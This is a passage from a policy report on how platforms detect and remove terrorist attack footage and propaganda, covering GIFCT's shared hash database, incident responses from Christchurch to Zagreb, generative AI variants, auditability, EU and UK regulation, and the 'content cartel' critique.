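Facebook then hashed the video and began to block copies. In the first 24 hours it stopped more than 1.2 million at upload and removed about 300,000 after users had posted them. Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022) counts the 1.2 million on top of a total of 1.5 million, but Sonderby's statement shows that the total includes them.

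Of the copies it found, Facebook therefore blocked about 80% before anyone could see them on the site. Like the proactive rate, this figure leaves out whatever Facebook never found. The company kept removing material for months, and by 30 September it had taken down 4.5 million items related to the attack, 97% of them before any user reported them, according to RNZ's *Facebook reports removing millions of Christchurch mosque shooting posts* (2019). The other 3% amounts to about 135,000 items.

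The 300,000 copies got through mainly because people had changed the video so much. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. According to Rosen, a core group repeatedly uploaded edited versions to defeat detection, but many other people made matching harder by accident. They filmed televisions with their phones, recorded their computer screens, or cut the footage into new formats for websites. Some wanted to condemn the attack. Rosen contrasted this with official ISIS propaganda, which a small group of supporters distributes and broadcasters do not normally repeat.

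Once Facebook found a new version, it could hash that version too, and it shared more than 800 versions through GIFCT. An edited copy therefore escaped matching only until somebody noticed it. But 1.5 million uploads across 800 versions is an average of nearly 1,900 each, so even a short delay could let many copies through. Facebook also used an experimental system that compared soundtracks and could recognise some recordings whose picture had changed too much for the visual hashes.

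Facebook banned the footage entirely, including short extracts in news reports and posts meant to raise awareness. The ban made automatic blocking practical because the software did not have to distinguish supporters from journalists, but it also meant that Facebook blocked legitimate reporting.

Afterwards, Facebook began restricting Facebook Live for people who had broken certain rules, and it told Ofcom that it had cut the average time its software took to find a violation in a live video. New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, in which governments and companies promised to work against terrorist content and coordinate during a crisis. In April 2019 Australia made it a crime for hosting companies to fail to report or remove certain violent footage. GIFCT created its Content Incident Protocol.

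Facebook decided against a broadcast delay like those used in live television. Rosen argued that there were too many broadcasts for a delay to help, and that a delay would slow user reports and therefore the emergency services. A delay would also give software more time to stop a broadcast before it reached viewers, but this would have made no difference at Christchurch because the software did not recognise the attack at all.

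### From Halle to Zagreb

GIFCT first used the protocol on 9 October 2019, when a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and killed two people. He streamed the attack on Twitch for 35 minutes. About five people watched it live, but more than 2,000 saw a later recording, according to *Twitch Hosted a Livestream of the German Synagogue Shooting for 35 Minutes* (Segarra, 2019).

According to GIFCT (2019), the founding companies were in contact from about 5:00 a.m. Pacific time but learned only at about 9:15 that the attacker's video was circulating. GIFCT activated the protocol 54 minutes later. By the next morning, members had shared hashes of 36 distinct videos. Adam Hadley, the head of Tech Against Terrorism, credited the protocol with keeping re-uploads low (Tech Against Terrorism, 2019). He may have been right, but re-uploads may also have been low because fewer people wanted to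 share this footage.

Four days after the Halle attack, somebody uploaded a new neo-Nazi propaganda video to YouTube that contained a clip of the attacker's footage. It stayed up for about 16 hours, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Clip from Halle Shooter’s Video Included in Neo-Nazi Propaganda Video on YouTube*. The Project asked how this could happen if YouTube was checking uploads against the hash of the attacker's video. YouTube may have missed the clip because the hash of the full video does not resemble the hash of a different video that shares only a few seconds with it. Comparing individual frames rather than whole videos would be more likely to find the clip.

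In May 2022, Twitch ended the Buffalo attacker's broadcast within two minutes of the first shots, much faster than the response to the Christchurch or Halle attacks. At most 28 people watched any of it live, but somebody recorded the footage, and Ofcom reports that millions of people saw it on other services. Ending a broadcast quickly limits the live audience and the length of the footage, but copies can still spread from a single recording.

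GIFCT allowed hash sharing for about 26 hours. GIFCT's *Debrief on Buffalo, New York CIP Activation* (2022) reports that members added roughly 740 visually distinct images and 130 visually distinct videos. Each of these items is a cluster of hashes for images or videos that look the same, or nearly the same, to a person. GIFCT took the counts as evidence that people had made significant efforts to produce variants. The counts may also include ordinary screenshots and extracts, as they did after Christchurch.

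Links were a further problem. Facebook told Ofcom that users of Facebook and Instagram had mainly spread links to copies on other sites rather than the footage. GIFCT had announced a year earlier that it would add hashes of web addresses, but the system was not ready. HSToday reported that five days after the attack, researchers at the ADL, an American organisation that monitors extremism, could still find the footage on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and Reddit.

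Platforms can also make broadcasting harder, which does not depend on software recognising an attack. In 2022, for instance, YouTube required users to have at least 50 subscribers before they could broadcast from a phone. Such a rule also excludes many harmless users.

GIFCT replaced its old protocol in September 2025 with three kinds of response. A Perpetrator Content Incident covers attacks whose perpetrators produced images or video, and only this response opens the database to hashes of that material. A Digital Footprint Incident covers attackers who had a significant online presence but recorded nothing. An Incident Advisory covers events that are still unclear. After an activation, members receive a bulletin about the attack and the ideology behind it.

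GIFCT activated the framework 28 times in 2026 up to 10 November, compared with 14 times in all of 2025, according to its *Incident Response Activity*. Ten of the 28 activations involved perpetrators' own content, up from two the year before, and six of those ten came between 14 September and 21 October. The rise coincided with a wave of school attacks in 15 countries, which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue describes in *How the true crime community is fueling a global school violence crisis*.

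The activation for Zagreb, Croatia, began on 14 September 2026 and lasted just under 23 hours. GIFCT alerted its members and the Croatian government and opened the database to hashes of the attacker's content. *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event in Zagreb* (GIFCT, 2026) reports that members added only about three distinct items. The event was probably a high school stabbing that wounded two people, which ABC News reported on 11 September in *High school stabbing in Croatia leaves 2 wounded and attacker detained* (2026). If so, hash sharing began three days later, perhaps because the footage took time to surface.

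Other recent counts are also mostly low. GIFCT (2026) reported about 110 items after an attack in San Diego in May, about six after one in Montreal in June, and about four after one in Schongau, Germany, in July.

| Attack | Hash sharing open for | Distinct items added |
|---|---:|---:|
| Halle, 2019 | 22 hours | 36 |
| Buffalo, 2022 | 26 hours | 870 |
| Memphis, 2022 | 18 hours | 50 |
| San Diego, 2026 | 46 hours | 110 |
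| Montreal, 2026 | 34 hours | 6 |
| Schongau, 2026 | 23 hours | 4 |
| Zagreb, 2026 | 23 hours | 3 |

The low counts of 2026 could mean that the response has improved, but they could equally mean that few people tried to spread the footage or that members missed some versions. X, where copies of the Buffalo footage circulated when it was still Twitter, has also left GIFCT.

GIFCT used the same protocol for the Memphis shootings of September 2022 as it had for Buffalo four months earlier. Members added about 50 items, nearly all videos, according to GIFCT (2022). Ofcom concluded that the companies' response had very little effect on how far the footage spread, and that the Buffalo footage spread further because of a small group of committed supporters. Two attacks are not enough to establish this, but they show that the number of items added depends heavily on how much people want to share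 the footage.

### What generative AI changes

Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, sound or video on request, makes altered copies and new items easier to produce. Suppose 1,000 supporters of a group each upload the same poster. Once a reviewer has confirmed one copy, a single hash can catch the other 999. If each supporter instead asks an AI tool to redraw the poster with a different layout, the hash of one version may catch none of the others. Adding all 1,000 hashes to the database would not help much if supporters can make 1,000 new versions the next day.

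A classifier could still recognise many of the new posters. It might even do better in one respect than it would on identical copies, because if it misses one poster it will miss every copy, whereas 1,000 different posters give it 1,000 separate chances. But this works only if the posters share features with the training examples. A group could present its message as a cartoon or a polished news programme, and the training examples may include no propaganda in those styles. Machine translation could also turn one speech into dozens of languages, including some for which the platform has few labelled examples.

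The database's criteria could also cause difficulties. An activation might not cover an AI-generated re-creation of an attack, because it contains none of the attacker's footage and the attacker did not make it. The re-creation might have to pass GIFCT's four general tests instead.

Extremists already use generative AI. In November 2023, Tech Against Terrorism reported that it had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and extremist channels. After the attack on a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, ISIS supporters circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. According to GIFCT's annual report, its academic research arm, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), still treated generative AI as a frontier issue in its 2025 work. These examples show that supporters make propaganda with AI, but not that this propaganda escapes detection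 more often than other propaganda.

The larger fear is that AI-made variants will overwhelm matching. Hadley warned in 2023 that terrorists could destroy hash sharing as a solution by using generative AI to manipulate images on a large scale. According to GIFCT, a working group that later reviewed the incident framework expressed widespread concern about a "potential rise" in AI-generated content around attacks.

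The 2026 incident counts of three, four and six give little sign so far that people are producing AI variants of attack footage in large numbers. This is weak evidence, though, because the counts leave out any variants that members miss. A better test would take AI-made and conventional propaganda from the same group and month and compare how much of each got past the platforms' matching and classifiers.

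Platforms can respond with language models that work from a written policy and so need no retraining for each new style, but these models cost more to run than a hash comparison. If supporters stop sharing identical copies, platforms will have to use these models on more uploads, and small companies will find this hardest to afford.

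## What outsiders can see and check

GIFCT publishes its criteria for adding entries to its database, but a user whose video is removed after a match cannot look up the entry that caused it. Publishing a rule does not show how a platform applies it. Outsiders may want to know what the rule is, why a platform removed a particular post, how often the system makes mistakes, and whether someone independent can examine the system.

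| What outsiders want | Shared hash database | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| To know the rule | Good: GIFCT publishes its entry criteria | Partial: platforms publish their policies, but the model applies a learned approximation |
| To know why one post disappeared | Partial: a match leads to one entry with labels, but only members can see it | Poor: a score has no simple explanation |
| To know the error rate | Poor: GIFCT publishes none for matches | Partial: Meta publishes an average that covers many kinds of content |
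| To audit the system | Poor: hashes do not show the content | Partial: testing is easy, but companies control access |

Some of these scores could improve without new technology. For example, a platform could tell a user that a video matched an entry labelled "recruitment". The good score for the rule is a little generous, because outsiders can't tell from the entry criteria which labels a member uses or whether it removes matches automatically.

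### Why a hash list is hard to audit

Anyone who has the list, a file and the match threshold can work out whether the file matches an entry. It is much harder to check whether an entry belongs on the list, because an auditor who received all 2.4 million hashes would see only strings of characters.

GIFCT has this problem too, because the companies that contributed the hashes keep the original files. To check the database's quality in 2022, it had to ask several members to look up their own entries (GIFCT, 2022).

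The members may no longer have the files either. A company usually keeps a removed file for a limited period, partly in case the user appeals. The *Human Rights Assessment* (2021), which GIFCT commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), notes that American law lets companies keep most such content for only 90 days unless the authorities ask them to preserve it. GIFCT's general policy is to leave the hash in the database after that so that members can still catch new copies, which means an entry can remain after the only evidence that it was correct has been deleted.

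Missing files can make an audit almost useless. Suppose an auditor picks 1,000 entries at random, finds that 200 of the original files are missing, and judges that 8 of the other 800 are wrong. The error rate among the entries checked is 1%. The rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%, depending on how many of the missing items were wrong.

An auditor could avoid part of this problem by sampling recent matches instead of entries, because the platform receives a new copy of the item with every match. Such a sample would also give more weight to the entries that affect the most users, where a mistake does the most damage. However, the auditor would have to see users' posts, including private ones on some services.

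Outsiders could also check files they already have. An archive of war footage, for example, could hash its videos and ask GIFCT whether any were on the list. But supporters of an armed group could use the same service to test edited copies until one no longer matched, so GIFCT would have to restrict it to organisations it had vetted. BSR has suggested a similar compromise to the Tech Coalition, an alliance of companies working against online child sexual abuse. Some information about the coalition's signal-sharing programme would be public, and a select group would see the rest.

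### Testing a classifier from outside

Outsiders can count a classifier's mistakes without understanding how the model works. An auditor can run it on 1,000 news reports about ISIS and 1,000 propaganda posts and see how many it gets wrong. The auditor can also change one detail at a time. If a post scores 0.3 in English and 0.8 in an accurate Arabic translation, the language has affected the score. The test doesn't show why, and a person can't find the reason by reading the classifier's billions of weights.

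The results of a classifier audit also go out of date. When a company retrains its model, thousands of scores may change at once, so an audit from January may not describe the system running in June. A hash list changes one entry at a time, and an auditor can compare the old list with the new one.

Lack of access is the main practical obstacle to outside testing. Anyone can download and test OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, but a platform's own classifier runs on the company's computers. Researchers could post test items on the live service, but they would not know whether a hash match, a classifier or a reviewer had caused a removal. Posting real propaganda can also be a crime.

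Majumdar and colleagues got around this on Bluesky by labelling random posts themselves and comparing their labels with the platform's. This let them measure Bluesky's precision and recall without seeing its software. The method works poorly on a platform that deletes what it flags, because researchers cannot collect posts the software blocked at upload.

### What GIFCT publishes

GIFCT publishes its entry criteria, the number of hashes and distinct items, the share with each label, and the names of the connected companies. It also reported that no government formally requested data from the database in 2022 or 2023.

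The hash-sharing chapters of GIFCT's annual reports for 2022 to 2025 do not include how many uploads matched a hash, how many of those uploads members removed, or how many users appealed and won. GIFCT requires each member to handle appeals and publish a regular transparency report, but that report need only contain "numbers of takedowns in general". A member can therefore comply without disclosing how many of its removals concerned terrorism or how many began with a shared hash.

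Since 2019, members have been able to record whether they agree with an entry and its labels, and this feedback is the closest thing to an accuracy figure. The company that adds a hash automatically counts as agreeing with it, so GIFCT treats a hash as having feedback only after a second response.

| End of year | Hashes with feedback | Share of all hashes | What members disputed |
|---|---:|---:|---|
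| 2022 (October) | 34,014 | 1.63% | 6% of these did not meet the criteria |
| 2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% | Entry criteria: under 0.01%; labels: 5% |
| 2024 | about 46,000 | about 2% | No figure; the "vast majority" agreed |
| 2025 | about 48,000 | about 2% | No figure; the "vast majority" agreed |

The counts for 2024 and 2025 are estimates from the rounded share of 2%.

The 6% in 2022 was about 2,000 hashes. GIFCT also expressed it as 0.097% of the whole database, which is misleading because it counts every hash without feedback as correct. The 6% can't be extrapolated to the whole database either (which would give about 126,000 wrong hashes) because, as GIFCT warned, members did not choose hashes for feedback at random. They tend to respond when they have a question about an entry, so doubtful entries are probably over-represented. GIFCT added that many of the disputes came from differences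 between companies' policies.

A year later, the share disputed under the entry criteria was below 0.01%, according to GIFCT (2025) in its report for 2023. Taken literally, that is fewer than five of the 45,000 hashes. GIFCT did not explain the drop. Members may have withdrawn most of the disputed hashes, or GIFCT may have changed how it counted disagreement. Its next two reports gave no percentage for disagreement, so outsiders now learn less about disputed entries than they did in 2022.

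The lack of feedback on the other 98% of hashes does not mean that members agree with them. Some hashes may never have matched an upload. For others, a member may have blocked the match automatically, or a reviewer may have agreed without recording it. In its report for 2024, GIFCT (2025) acknowledged that members face barriers to giving feedback and said it was trying to address them.

The members' 2022 review of their own entries is also hard to interpret. They sampled hashes of material from UN-listed groups, hashes from attacks, and hashes another member had disputed. They reported no significant quality errors, but GIFCT published neither the sample sizes nor the number of mistakes. The companies were also checking their own work, and a reviewer who shares the original reviewer's assumptions may repeat the error.

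The review found a few wrong labels and even fewer items that failed the criteria, though all of those items had some link to extremist material. Mistakes were slightly more common among hashes with feedback from another member, which suggests that feedback helps find them.

In a separate case, a member withdrew two hashes of a music video that was not violent, graphic or explicit because of feedback from another company. The correction depended on that second company looking at the video and deciding to respond. When a member withdraws a hash, the others see the change the next time they access the database.

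The figures on withdrawals are just as incomplete. GIFCT reported that members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025 and that the total grew by the same number. If both statements were exact, members withdrew no hashes that year. One of them is probably loosely worded, so outsiders cannot tell how many hashes members withdrew.

The largest recent change was in 2024, when the number of distinct videos fell by nearly a fifth, from about 96,000 to 78,000. GIFCT said that members had been reviewing their hashes and removing those they no longer needed. It would be alarming if thousands had been withdrawn for failing the criteria, whereas withdrawals for expired files would have little bearing on accuracy. GIFCT could show which it was by publishing a count for each of its four reasons for withdrawal, which would not help anyone evade detection.

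### Three reviews and their results

According to Just Security, dozens of civil society organisations had raised concerns about the database's lack of transparency by the time it held just over 200,000 hashes. In 2021, BSR found that nearly everyone it consulted wanted a third party to review the database, and that they disagreed mainly about how. BSR suggested timing such reviews to fit GIFCT's annual reports.

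BSR also found that companies used the database very differently. Large companies treated it as a "source of tips and signals" to add to their own systems, while small companies removed much more content because of it. BSR therefore wanted members, as well as GIFCT, to disclose how they used the database.

Some of those consulted feared that small companies, lacking staff, would remove matches without review. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* raises a similar concern. But people familiar with small companies told BSR that the opposite was often true, because companies without automated tools have to review matches by hand. Both accounts are plausible.

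GIFCT acted on many of BSR's 47 recommendations. It adopted a human rights policy, took over management of the database from Meta, and began to publish more detail about the database's contents. It made less progress on independent checking. Its 2022 progress tracker listed a recommendation to develop measures of how members use the database as postponed, and had no entry for a third-party review.

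Rasmussen (2021) responded in *HRIA Response Letter* to BSR's concern about a disproportionate focus on Islamist groups by pointing to GIFCT's review of its entry criteria. GIFCT then introduced optional ideology labels. In 2022, about 97% of the hashes with an ideology label were labeled Islamist, which GIFCT attributed to its original reliance on the UN list. But only 0.05% of all hashes had an ideology label that year, and only 7% had one at the end of 2023. The hash-sharing chapters for 2024 and 2025 do not break down hashes by ideology, so outsiders cannot check whether the balance has changed.

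A GIFCT working group of more than 50 experts looked at transparency more broadly in *Pathways to Meaningful Transparency* (Beall, Cocker et al., 2023). It reported that 15 of the world's 50 largest content-sharing services published reports specifically on terrorist and violent extremist content in 2022, up from five in 2020. Such content was known to have appeared on 28 of the 50. The reports were hard to compare because each company chose what to count and how to define it.

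The working group's members did not agree on what was missing. Some wanted more data on how much platforms removed, and others wanted to know how platforms made their decisions. The group made five recommendations to GIFCT:

- agree with members and partners on what transparency should achieve and which risks are acceptable
- hold an international citizens' assembly on how to balance safety and rights
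- develop a common but adaptable template for transparency reports
- help smaller companies to report
- require members to show that they are improving their reports and making them comparable.

GIFCT has done the most work on the recommendation to help smaller companies. In 2025 it started an in-house advisory programme, and three participating companies published their first transparency reports. Its membership rule still falls well short of the last recommendation, because members can report a total for all takedowns, which does not let anyone compare how two companies handle terrorist content.

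The review led by START concentrated on the database itself. GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups* describes the task as examining the entry criteria, finding gaps and suggesting how to expand the criteria. The researchers met members and experts from six government and civil society organisations during 2024. Their report, published in February 2025, also covered how members used the database and how well it worked.

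GIFCT had promised to carry out the report's recommendations in 2025, but its hash-sharing chapter for that year does not list them or record which ones it adopted. Feedback stayed at about 2%, and the chapter contains no error rate. GIFCT may have made some changes to the database, but outsiders cannot confirm this from the published figures.

### What could carry over from child abuse images

By contrast, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and helps to get them removed, has its own analysts view every item before it is hashed and grade it against British law. The IWF can therefore explain each entry without relying on a company to remember why it was added, and inspectors can compare its decisions with the images. An agreement between prosecutors and the police protects the analysts when they handle material that would be illegal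 for most people to possess.

The analysts can usually decide from the image alone, because an image of a child being raped is illegal whoever posts it. There are exceptions. In December 2008 the IWF put a Wikipedia page on its separate list of web addresses for internet providers to block, because the page showed the cover of a 1976 rock album with a naked girl on it. The IWF reversed the decision within days, citing how long the image had existed and how widely available it was. Outsiders could dispute that decision because they could see which page was blocked, but a wrong entry in a hash list is much harder to notice.

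Tech Against Terrorism's *Understanding Hash List Sizes* notes that context matters far more often for terrorist material. A central analyst could confirm that ISIS made a video and that it calls for murder, which is most of what GIFCT's entry criteria require. But the analyst could not know whether a future upload would come from a supporter, a reporter or an archive, so platforms would still need to review matches.

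Checking the whole database would be manageable. At five minutes each, its 408,000 distinct items would take about 34,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 20 people. Checking a random sample would take much less time. If an auditor checked 3,000 randomly chosen items and found no mistakes, the true error rate would very probably be below 0.1%, which is about 400 items across the database.

Keeping the files would be harder than paying the analysts, because possessing or hosting terrorist material is illegal in many countries. BSR recommended that GIFCT bring governments and other groups together to discuss legal exceptions for removed content that may later serve as evidence. GIFCT was still working on this in 2022. Similar exceptions could cover files kept for audits, but the people BSR interviewed were reluctant to have GIFCT store this evidence itself.

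Tech Against Terrorism offers a partial model because it keeps an archive of verified files and uses both people and software to check its hashes. An organisation like this could check new entries for GIFCT, starting with those labelled "glorification", where the judgement is most subjective.

Outside inspection should carry over most easily, because it does not depend on the type of content. A retired judge and a few specialists could examine a random sample of entries each year and publish the number of mistakes they find without publishing the items. This would be close to the third-party review that BSR's interviewees wanted.

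### What EU law makes platforms report

Beall and colleagues expected the EU's Digital Services Act to begin a shift from voluntary to compulsory reporting. The Act has applied in full since February 2024. It requires online platforms, except small ones, to publish a report at least once a year on what they use automated moderation for, indicators of its accuracy, its possible error rate, and any safeguards. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and have an independent audit every year.

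When a platform removes a post, it must also give the user a statement of reasons that includes whether software was used to detect the post or to make the decision. This helps users understand why a post disappeared, but the platform does not have to specify whether the software matched a hash or used a classifier. The user therefore may not know whether to argue that a database entry is wrong or that a model misclassified the post.

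Online platforms send their statements of reasons for moderation decisions to a public database run by the European Commission. Researchers can count the automated decisions in it, but they cannot use those counts to compare the errors of hash matching and classifiers, because the entries do not distinguish between the two.

A separate EU regulation, which introduced the one-hour removal deadline, requires hosting services that acted against terrorist content to publish an annual report. They must describe how they find such content and stop it from reappearing, and give the number and outcomes of complaints. However, they need to count only removals that follow official orders or special measures for services that an authority has found to be exposed to terrorist content. A company can leave out matches it removes voluntarily under its own rules.

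Neither law guarantees an accuracy figure for terrorist content, and Meta's voluntary precision figures do not provide one because they average over many kinds of content. The Digital Services Act does not define accuracy, so a platform might report the share of automated removals it later reversed, which can be far below the true error rate. Suppose software removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly, and only 200 of the users affected by those mistakes appeal. If 150 win, the platform has reversed 1.5% of its removals, although 10% were mistakes.

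The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to break down their accuracy figures by language, but only for the official languages of EU countries. They therefore don't have to publish separate figures for Arabic, in which Meta's wrongful removals were a particular problem in 2021.

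## Who decides what is removed

When a platform removes a video because of a shared hash, at least three parties were involved in the decision. GIFCT set the criteria for the database, one member company judged that the video met them, and the platform decided what to do about the match. When a classifier leads to the removal, the platform has usually made all of these decisions itself. Governments increasingly influence both methods, and Britain's regulator now recommends hash matching for terrorist content.

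### How GIFCT is run

An Operating Board of companies governs GIFCT. Three of the founders, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, sit on the board, and the other members can elect up to two more companies each year. GIFCT announced in late 2025 that they had elected Discord and Twitch for 2026, so the three founders hold a majority of the five seats. At its members' meeting in November 2026, GIFCT said it was opening another elected seat, and the result of the vote was still to come. If each seat has one vote, the founders could no longer outvote the elected companies on a six-seat board.

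The Board also provides GIFCT's operating budget. In 2025, GIFCT received about $3.8 million in contributions and spent about $3.2 million. It also made membership dues compulsory that year, which should make it less dependent on the founders if the dues come to cover much of its spending.

The Board influences removals most directly after an attack. In 2025, GIFCT and its members alerted one another to 113 violent incidents, and GIFCT activated its Incident Response Framework for 14 of them. Members can share hashes of an attacker's own footage only after a formal decision by the Board and, where needed, the executive director. GIFCT then reviews the material and informs members and the relevant governments. In 2026, the five companies on the Board therefore decide which attackers' footage qualifies. A wider vote would be more representative but slower, and copies can spread within minutes.

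Outsiders' only formal role has been to advise, through the committee that GIFCT set up in 2020. On 18 November 2026 GIFCT announced a new Independent Advisory Council, part of a move to what it calls a "more flexible, integrated, and expertise-driven model". Greater flexibility may bring in better specialists, but outsiders would gain more influence if the Board had to respond publicly to the council's advice.

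A company that wants to join GIFCT has to meet six criteria. It must:

- publicly forbid terrorist or violent extremist activity
- let users report content and appeal against decisions
- explain how it uses automated tools, or at least show interest in the hash database or similar technology
- publish regular transparency reports
- commit publicly to respecting human rights under the UN's principles for business
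- support civil society groups that work against terrorism and violent extremism.

GIFCT helps applicants meet the membership criteria, reviews their human rights commitments, and then confirms new members together with the Board and existing members. The criteria cover whether a company has rules and procedures, but each company defines terrorism for itself. A company that bans any praise of an armed group and one that bans only calls for violence can therefore both qualify.

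Only GIFCT and members that have signed the information-sharing agreement can access the database, so a government cannot add an entry directly. GIFCT can create hashes itself. In 2025, investigators at member companies helped develop a separate non-disclosure agreement for exchanging information other than hashes.

GIFCT's *Membership* now lists 44 members, up from 39 at the end of 2025, including Bluesky, Linktree and Spotify. X, a founding member, left in 2025 but remained under outside pressure. In May 2026 it promised the British regulator that it would review suspected illegal terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, according to Ofcom (2026). That promise covers only posts that people report through a special UK form, so it does not replace checking uploads against other companies' hashes.

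### One company's classifier

A platform that runs its own classifier needs nobody's agreement to change it.

| Decision | Shared hash database | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | GIFCT's criteria for entries, then each member's own policy | The platform's policy |
| Which examples count as terrorist | The member that adds the entry | The platform, through its labels and training data |
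| How close an upload must be | Each member's match threshold | The platform's score threshold |
| What happens to a flagged upload | Each member decides | The platform decides |

Suppose two video sites use the same classifier, and it gives a post praising a separatist group a score of 0.8. One site automatically deletes everything above 0.75, so it removes the post. The other deletes nothing automatically and sends posts above 0.7 to a reviewer, who should leave the post up if the site's policy doesn't cover that group. The two sites may therefore treat the same post differently even if both apply their policies correctly.

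A company that controls its own system can change it quickly. Meta narrowed its automated searches on its own in January 2025, whereas GIFCT took nearly two years to consult its members and publish new entry criteria. Companies also differ in what they remove, so someone whose satire Facebook keeps deleting may be able to post it on Bluesky.

But a company can have a great deal of power over speech without sharing hashes. A change to Facebook's classifier may affect far more people than a bad database entry that a dozen small services act on. Users have no vote on Facebook's policy either, so the objection that unelected companies decide what people may say applies to classifiers as well as to shared databases.

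### The content cartel argument

The best-known criticism of shared removal systems is legal scholar Evelyn Douek's essay *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It describes arrangements in which platforms work together to remove content or users without adequate oversight. The word "cartels" compares these platforms to companies that agree on prices instead of competing. If every large platform applies the same decision, a user who disagrees with it can't avoid it by switching to another large platform. Douek accepts that cooperation can be useful and asks for transparency and accountability rather than an end to it.

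Her case comes down to five premises:

1. A few large companies build and control the shared system.
2. Their judgements spread to smaller companies, which have little capacity to question them.
3. People outside the system cannot see or contest its decisions, and cooperation makes it harder to tell which company is responsible.
4. The existence of an industry body makes the decisions look more legitimate than they are.
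5. Companies start with the clearest cases and then extend the system to more disputed speech.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, took up the phrase later that year. In *One Database to Rule Them All*, Svea Windwehr and Jillian York emphasised that there is no agreed definition of terrorism. When companies share decisions about borderline material, one company's definition can therefore affect speech on many services. They also worried about the loss of human rights evidence.

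In December 2016, just after the four founding companies announced the database, Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that it would set a precedent for censorship across many sites and attract governments that wanted to suppress speech. A government that wants a video removed usually has to persuade or compel each platform separately. With a shared database, it may need to persuade only one company to add the hash. Douek is mainly concerned with the companies' power, while Llansó's argument would apply even if the companies had good intentions.

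Defenders of sharing reply that small services lack the means to act alone. A file host with five employees cannot follow dozens of armed groups in as many languages. Without a shared list, it would probably miss most of their videos until somebody complained, rather than judge each one carefully itself. Sharing may also help competition, because otherwise only the largest companies could afford to meet governments' demands.

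GIFCT's own reply is that members keep their own rules and decide for themselves what to do with a match.

Attack footage spreads between services faster than any one company can track it. If Facebook had not shared hashes of the Christchurch video, other platforms would have had to find each of its 800 or more versions themselves. This is a strong reason to share hashes of a filmed massacre, but a weaker reason to share those of a poster that glorifies an old attack, because the poster spreads more slowly and companies are more likely to disagree about it.

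The evidence supports some of Douek's premises much better than others. Large companies have most of the control, since three founders hold Board seats without election and the Board decides when members may share attack footage. The elected seats have weakened their control a little. GIFCT's 2025 report does not break the hashes down by contributor, so outsiders cannot tell whether the founders also supply most of the entries.

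There is less evidence that smaller companies simply adopt the founders' judgements. BSR found that the database influenced removals more at small companies than at large ones, but heard conflicting accounts of whether small companies reviewed matches before removing them. Nobody outside GIFCT knows how often a member removes a match without reviewing it.

The complaint about scrutiny has the best support, since users cannot look up entries and GIFCT publishes no error rate for matches.

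GIFCT tells prospective members that joining enhances "a company's credibility with policymakers, users, and civil society". Companies have to earn some of that credibility, for instance by allowing appeals. But the membership criteria don't test whether a company's removals are correct, so membership is poor evidence that they are.

The database has also expanded well beyond the UN list, as Douek expected, although some of the pressure came from critics who thought the original rule overlooked white supremacists. The published criteria are still fairly narrow, with no sign of a general move into ordinary political speech. Members may next share different kinds of information. GIFCT planned a group for 2026 whose topics include "user journey mapping", which suggests tracking how people move between services as well as which files they post.

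"Cartel" is too strong a word for GIFCT. A price cartel works only if its members keep to the agreement, and they often punish those who don't. GIFCT's members can ignore any entry, and X was able to leave. But the companies have created a powerful system that outsiders cannot check, which is a serious problem even if they never agree on a single removal.

### From promises to legal duties

Governments influenced these systems from the start, first through public pressure and then through voluntary agreements. The Christchurch Call is the main example of these agreements. New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched it in Paris on 15 May 2019, two months after the attacks. Its first supporters were seventeen countries, the European Commission and eight technology companies. The United States initially stayed out, citing free speech, but joined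 in 2021.

The Call has no legal force. Governments promised to enforce their own laws in a way that respects human rights, and companies promised transparent measures to prevent uploads of terrorist content and stop it from spreading. The text mentions expanding shared databases of hashes and web addresses.

This kind of agreement can influence companies without a court considering whether the content is illegal. A company that promises governments it will use a shared database may find it awkward to stop, even if it is legally free to. GIFCT also moved closer to governments in June 2025, when it signed a memorandum on close cooperation with the UN Security Council's counter-terrorism directorate. None of this shows that governments have chosen entries in the database, but they could influence it indirectly. A police unit can report a video to a member company, which may remove it under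 its own rules and then share the hash.

The European Union's regulation on terrorist content online lets an authority in any EU country order a hosting service to delete content or block access to it across the EU within one hour. The authority must normally explain the procedure to a service at least 12 hours before sending it a first order. The authority in the country where the service has its main establishment can review an order from another country and reject it if it seriously violates the regulation or fundamental rights. A service that systematically misses the deadline risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

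A removal order concerns particular items that an authority has judged, so it does not require a service to search for anything. The regulation's *specific measures* come closer to requiring a search. An authority can decide that a service is exposed to terrorist content, for example because it received two or more final removal orders in the past year. The service must then take steps to protect itself, such as adding moderators, making reporting easier or using technical tools.

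The service chooses the measures, and the authority judges whether they are enough. Under the regulation, this duty cannot require a service to use automated tools or to monitor all uploads. Services that use automated tools must have safeguards, particularly human review. The law also protects material published for journalism, education, art or research.

The European Commission's original 2018 proposal would have let authorities impose proactive measures, including automated detection, on services that had not done enough. The final text dropped this after strong opposition in the European Parliament. It was therefore realistic to worry that voluntary tools would become compulsory, but the political process largely prevented that in this case. A small service with a one-hour deadline and nobody on duty at night may still decide that automatic blocking is its safest option.

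### Ofcom's decisions of November 2026

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services that let users share content and have links to the UK, including foreign services (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). The regulator, Ofcom, writes codes of practice that recommend ways to comply. On 16 November 2026, it published decisions on a large set of new measures first proposed in June 2025.

Ofcom's *Statement* recommends hash matching for terrorist content. It recommends technology that detects previously unidentified material only for images of child sexual abuse, so the new measures do not include running classifiers to find new terrorist propaganda, though services may still do so. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technology for a wider range of harms.

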